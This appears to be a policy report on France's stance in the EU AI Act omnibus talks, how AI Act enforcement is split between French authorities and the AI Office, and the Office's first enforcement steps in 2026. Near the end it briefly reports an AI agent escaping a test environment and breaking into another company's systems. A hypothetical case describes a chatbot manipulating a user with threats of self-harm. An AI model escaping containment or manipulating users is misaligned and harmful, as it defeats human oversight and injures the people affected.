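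France repeated the request in late February with Sweden, which also wanted to drop the documentation. France complained mainly about the burden of documentation. This was strange, because the Commission text it wanted back also required companies to document their assessment, so the practical difference was registration. Germany replied that registering takes little effort once a company has done the assessment, and that without registration the authorities can't see which systems are in use. Germany had the better argument, since a supervisor can't request the file on a system it doesn't know exists. The next compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept registration in a simpler form.

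France's second request was to remove proposed limits on using sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to check whether AI systems outside the high-risk category discriminate. The Council presidency wanted to allow this only when strictly necessary, and only for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. France argued that companies should look for bias in all their systems before it does serious harm. Belgium, the Netherlands and Poland wanted clearer limits or stronger safeguards, and the French senators Morin-Desailly and Daniel also opposed wider use of such data. The March compromise kept the strict necessity requirement. The final law apparently kept it as well, because Belgium regretted in its statement at adoption that the concept was not clearer.

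On both points France sided with companies that wanted fewer formalities. The start-up association France Digitale also supported less registration, but it disagreed with the government about AI literacy, the duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use. The government wanted this to remain mainly a duty of companies, while France Digitale welcomed its removal.

Several smaller French requests in the compiled comments also point in different directions:

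| Subject | What France asked for | France's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining decisions made with AI | People can learn the logic of a decision and what part a human played, but not how the system works internally | A broader duty would burden providers without helping the people affected |
| Regulatory sandboxes | States may give priority to certain sectors | States have different capacities and priorities |
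| Fines | States may fine breaches that the Act's article on penalties does not mention | Companies might otherwise ignore some duties |
| Cybersecurity | AI systems must also meet the general requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products | The AI Act's own measures are not sufficient |

France's requests on fines and cybersecurity would have made the rules stricter or easier to enforce. Germany wanted to loosen the cybersecurity rules, at least for financial companies, by counting compliance with financial-sector rules as compliance with the AI Act.

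Negotiators reached a deal on the omnibus on 6 May 2026, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it a week later. When the Council adopted the law in June, only Belgium and the Commission asked to put statements in the minutes. France did not submit one to explain its vote or to express regret about what it had failed to get.

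## How French authorities and the AI Office share enforcement

The AI omnibus moved some enforcement work from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office alone still enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities still enforce them for most AI systems. This division doesn't depend on a company's nationality, so no French authority can investigate the models of Mistral, a French company, under the AI Act.

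### Which systems moved to the AI Office

Article 75 determines which systems the AI Office supervises. Under the 2024 text, the Office had powers over a system if one company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The omnibus, in the text on EUR-Lex, makes the Office the only supervisor of these systems and adds two groups:

- systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer;
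- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when one group makes both the model and the system. These exceptions cover systems in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, and systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also cover certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. None of the exceptions applies to the very large platforms.

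The AI Office's exclusive role covers the company that provides the system. It covers a company that merely uses the system only if the two companies belong to the same group.

| Subject of the investigation | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Mistral model | AI Office | It supervises all general-purpose models |
| Mistral's own chatbot | AI Office | One company makes the model and the system |
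| A start-up's chatbot that runs on a Mistral model | French authorities | The two companies are separate |
| The same chatbot after Mistral buys the start-up | AI Office | Both companies now belong to one group |
| A chatbot inside a very large online platform | AI Office | The platform rule applies whoever made the model |
| A French employer that uses Mistral's chatbot to read its employees' emotions | French authorities | The employer only uses the system |

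The biggest AI developers sell chatbots that run on their own models, so French authorities have no direct power over the makers of the best-known products. Grok, for example, is part of X, a very large online platform, so the AI Office would handle any case against its maker.

### The AI Office's powers

Articles 88 to 94 cover general-purpose models. In the 2024 text, Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on models, and the Commission acts through the AI Office. The next articles set out how a case can develop:

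- **Article 89** lets the Office monitor model developers. Companies that build products on a model can complain to it about the developer.
- **Article 90** lets the scientific panel alert the Office to a serious risk from a model.
- **Article 91** lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- **Article 92** lets the Office test a model, including through access to its source code, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
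- **Article 93** lets the Commission ask a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.
- **Article 94** gives developers procedural rights, such as a hearing.

The AI Office has to consult the AI Board before it tests a model. The DGE can therefore comment on a planned test, including one of a Mistral model, but the Office doesn't have to follow the Board's advice.

The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Under the new Article 75a, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If an investigation finds a breach, the Office can also charge the company for the full cost of that investigation.

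National authorities have to help with these inspections, and the AI Office has to keep them informed. If the AI Office investigated Mistral's chatbot, it would have to send a French authority a copy of each information request and tell that authority about an inspection beforehand. It would also have to give notice before taking the chatbot off the French market, though none of these duties gives the French authority a veto.

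### How a French authority can ask for help

A French authority that needs the AI Office has four routes. The omnibus added the two that concern systems under the Office's own supervision.

| What the French authority has | What it can do | Deadline for the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded reasons to suspect a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises | Send a reasoned request through the single point of contact, under Article 75(2a) | Four months to say whether it will act |
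| A weaker suspicion about such a system | Ask for an assessment, under Article 75a(2) | None |
| An investigation of a high-risk system that has stalled for lack of information about the model | Ask the Office to obtain the information, under Article 75(3) | 30 days |
| A problem that seems to come from the model itself | Ask the Commission to use its powers over models, under Article 88(2) | None |

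A reasoned request must name the company, describe the facts and cite the provisions that the company may have broken. The AI Office has to take "utmost account" of the request and give reasons if it decides not to act. If it does act, it has to report major developments and the outcome. This is a fairly strong right for a national authority, although the AI Office has four months just to decide whether to start, which is a long wait when a product is harming people.

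The 30-day route will be of little use for now because it is for investigations of high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed the duties for those systems.

### Which French authority would enforce which ban

The DGE's September 2025 scheme divides enforcement of the original bans in Article 5 among the CNIL, the DGCCRF and Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online platforms.

| Prohibited practice | Authority in the French scheme |
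|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| Social scoring | DGCCRF and CNIL |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | CNIL |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | CNIL |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | CNIL |
| Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions or beliefs | CNIL |
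| Real-time facial recognition and similar identification by police | CNIL |

The CNIL would handle six of these eight practices, five of them alone. They include the policing practices for which France sought exceptions in the Council, so an independent authority would check how the police use those exceptions.

The same three authorities would enforce the transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. A wider group of authorities would oversee high-risk systems. The CNIL would cover most uses in employment, education and policing, and the banking supervisor ACPR would cover financial services. France's highest courts would supervise the systems that judicial authorities use. Medical devices, toys and other products would mostly stay with the bodies that already check them.

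This spares most companies a new regulator, as *EU AI Act Implementation* points out, but it also creates overlaps. The DGCCRF would oversee 14 kinds of AI use and Arcom seven, and they would share nearly all of them with at least one other authority. In a case involving a manipulative chatbot, the DGCCRF and Arcom would first have to agree on who leads the case.

Few of the 17 authorities can afford their own AI specialists, so the scheme has them share the expertise of two state bodies: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a government centre that analyses digital platforms. Both would help check whether systems comply. In a busy year, several regulators could be left waiting for the same few specialists.

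The omnibus has already made parts of the 2025 scheme out of date. The scheme assigns AI in machinery to three bodies, including the labour ministry, but the omnibus moved most of those rules into separate EU machinery law. It also added bans on non-consensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and the scheme names no authority to enforce them.

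### The law France still has to pass

France had until 2 August 2025 to designate its authorities. Sixteen months later, the law that would do so is still a bill.

The government first planned to designate the AI authorities through a November 2025 bill that adapts French law to various EU rules. It withdrew the provisions on AI authorities before the bill reached Parliament, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*. The Senate passed the rest of the bill at first reading on 18 February 2026 (Sénat, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, 2026), but that vote did not designate the authorities.

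The economy minister presented a new bill to the cabinet on 25 November 2026, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* (2026) reports that the bill's 52 articles cover subjects as different as foreign investment, environmental crime and the AI Act. The official file, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, lists the bill and its supporting documents but no vote in either chamber and no promulgation.

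The new bill could take a long time to pass. Parliament had not adopted the 2025 bill by 3 December 2026, more than a year after the government introduced it. If the new bill takes as long, it will not become law before about December 2027, when the first high-risk duties start. The presidential election in spring 2027 could delay it further, and Parliament could also change which authority gets which task.

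### What France can't do without it

The bans apply in France whether or not the bill passes, because an EU regulation binds companies directly. But France lacks an authority with the power to enforce them.

The CNIL, the DGCCRF and Arcom can't yet use the AI Act to demand a company's technical documents or inspect its premises, but they can still use their existing powers. The CNIL can investigate a system that misuses personal data, and the DGCCRF can act against a chatbot that deceives consumers. Data protection and consumer law cover many of the same cases as the AI Act, but not, for example, a system that manipulates people without misusing their data or selling them anything.

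The Act sets maximum fines and leaves each member state to write the rules for imposing them. Until the French Parliament passes those rules, French authorities can fine companies only under other laws, which set different limits.

A request to the AI Office is strongest when it goes through the single point of contact. France's scheme gives that role to the DGCCRF, but the AI Office could question the DGCCRF's formal requests while it lacks a legal designation. The missing designation also makes it unclear which French body the Office should notify when it has a duty to inform "the market surveillance authority".

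France's place in the sub-group of market surveillance authorities is more certain. In its July 2025 letter, the European Commission advised states that had not finished designating authorities to nominate people provisionally from the bodies they expected to choose. Each state could name one technical expert and a substitute by 15 September. By then France had an obvious candidate in the DGCCRF, but the letter predates the nominations and doesn't show whom France sent.

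A French official with a provisional seat can hear about other countries' cases and help plan joint work, but can't open a case under the Act in France. Only market surveillance authorities and the Commission may attend the meetings, so the DGE can't easily attend in that official's place.

### An invented case: the manipulative chatbot

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot in France that runs on another company's language model. Each company has a worldwide turnover of €1 billion. A user complains that the chatbot threatened to harm itself whenever he tried to cancel his subscription, and that he went into debt to keep paying. Suppose also that Parliament has passed the French law and kept the 2025 scheme.

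1. **The complaint reaches the DGCCRF.** It shares manipulation cases with Arcom, and the two agree that the DGCCRF will lead because the harm is to a consumer.
2. **The DGCCRF checks who owns what.** The companies are separate and the chatbot is not part of a very large platform, so the case stays in France. If one group owned both companies, the DGCCRF would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request and wait up to four months for an answer.
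3. **The DGCCRF investigates the chatbot.** It has to show more than unpleasant behaviour. Article 5 bans manipulative techniques only if they seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The DGCCRF asks for chat records and the instructions that the company gave the model, and PEReN helps to test the product.
4. **The evidence points to one company or both.** If the chatbot company told the model to make users feel guilty, the case can end in France with a fine for that company. If the threats also appear without any such instructions, the model may be part of the cause.
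5. **The DGCCRF turns to the AI Office.** It can't order the model developer to change anything under the Act. The 30-day route is probably closed, because a companion chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. The DGCCRF therefore asks the Commission to use its powers over models, with no deadline for a reply. The chatbot company can also complain about the developer.
6. **The AI Office decides what to do about the model.** It can demand documents, test the model and ask for changes.

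The AI Office might still find no breach. Article 5 bans manipulative systems, and only developers of models with systemic risk have safety duties for the model itself. A smaller model could therefore contribute to the harm without its developer breaking any rule on models.

The maximum fines also differ. For a prohibited practice, the limit is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a breach of the duties on models, it is €15 million or 3%. At a turnover of €1 billion, the chatbot company could face a fine of up to €70 million and the model developer up to €30 million. The percentages matter only for companies with a turnover above €500 million, since both fixed amounts are higher below that level. (For small and medium-sized companies that break the ban, the lower of the two amounts is the limit.)

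The higher limit applies to breaches of the ban, whichever authority enforces it. If one company made both the chatbot and the model, the AI Office would handle all the enforcement, and the company could in theory face both fines, totalling €100 million.

As of December 2026, the real case would probably go differently. The DGCCRF would have to treat it as a consumer protection case and could not impose a fine under the AI Act. The user could complain to the AI Office, which has no power over the chatbot company and could examine only the model.

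### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026, a few days after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The requests show that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

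The Commission asked some of the most advanced AI developers how they stop people, or AI, from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

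These are still early steps. A company that ignores a request can expect another one, and it risks a fine for not replying only after that. Virkkunen said in early September that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

Staffing could limit how much the Office can enforce. More than 30 copyright files would be a lot for 36 people who also have to test the most advanced models, although other units probably share the work. The omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget process. The Office also relies on outsiders to find problems. It has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser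 to support model testing.

France's role in these requests is unclear. Neither Euractiv nor Mätzler mentions a French authority, and the AI Office doesn't need one to question a model developer. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and Mistral, like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. Even confirmation that Mistral had received no request would mean little, because Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers it was already in close contact with.
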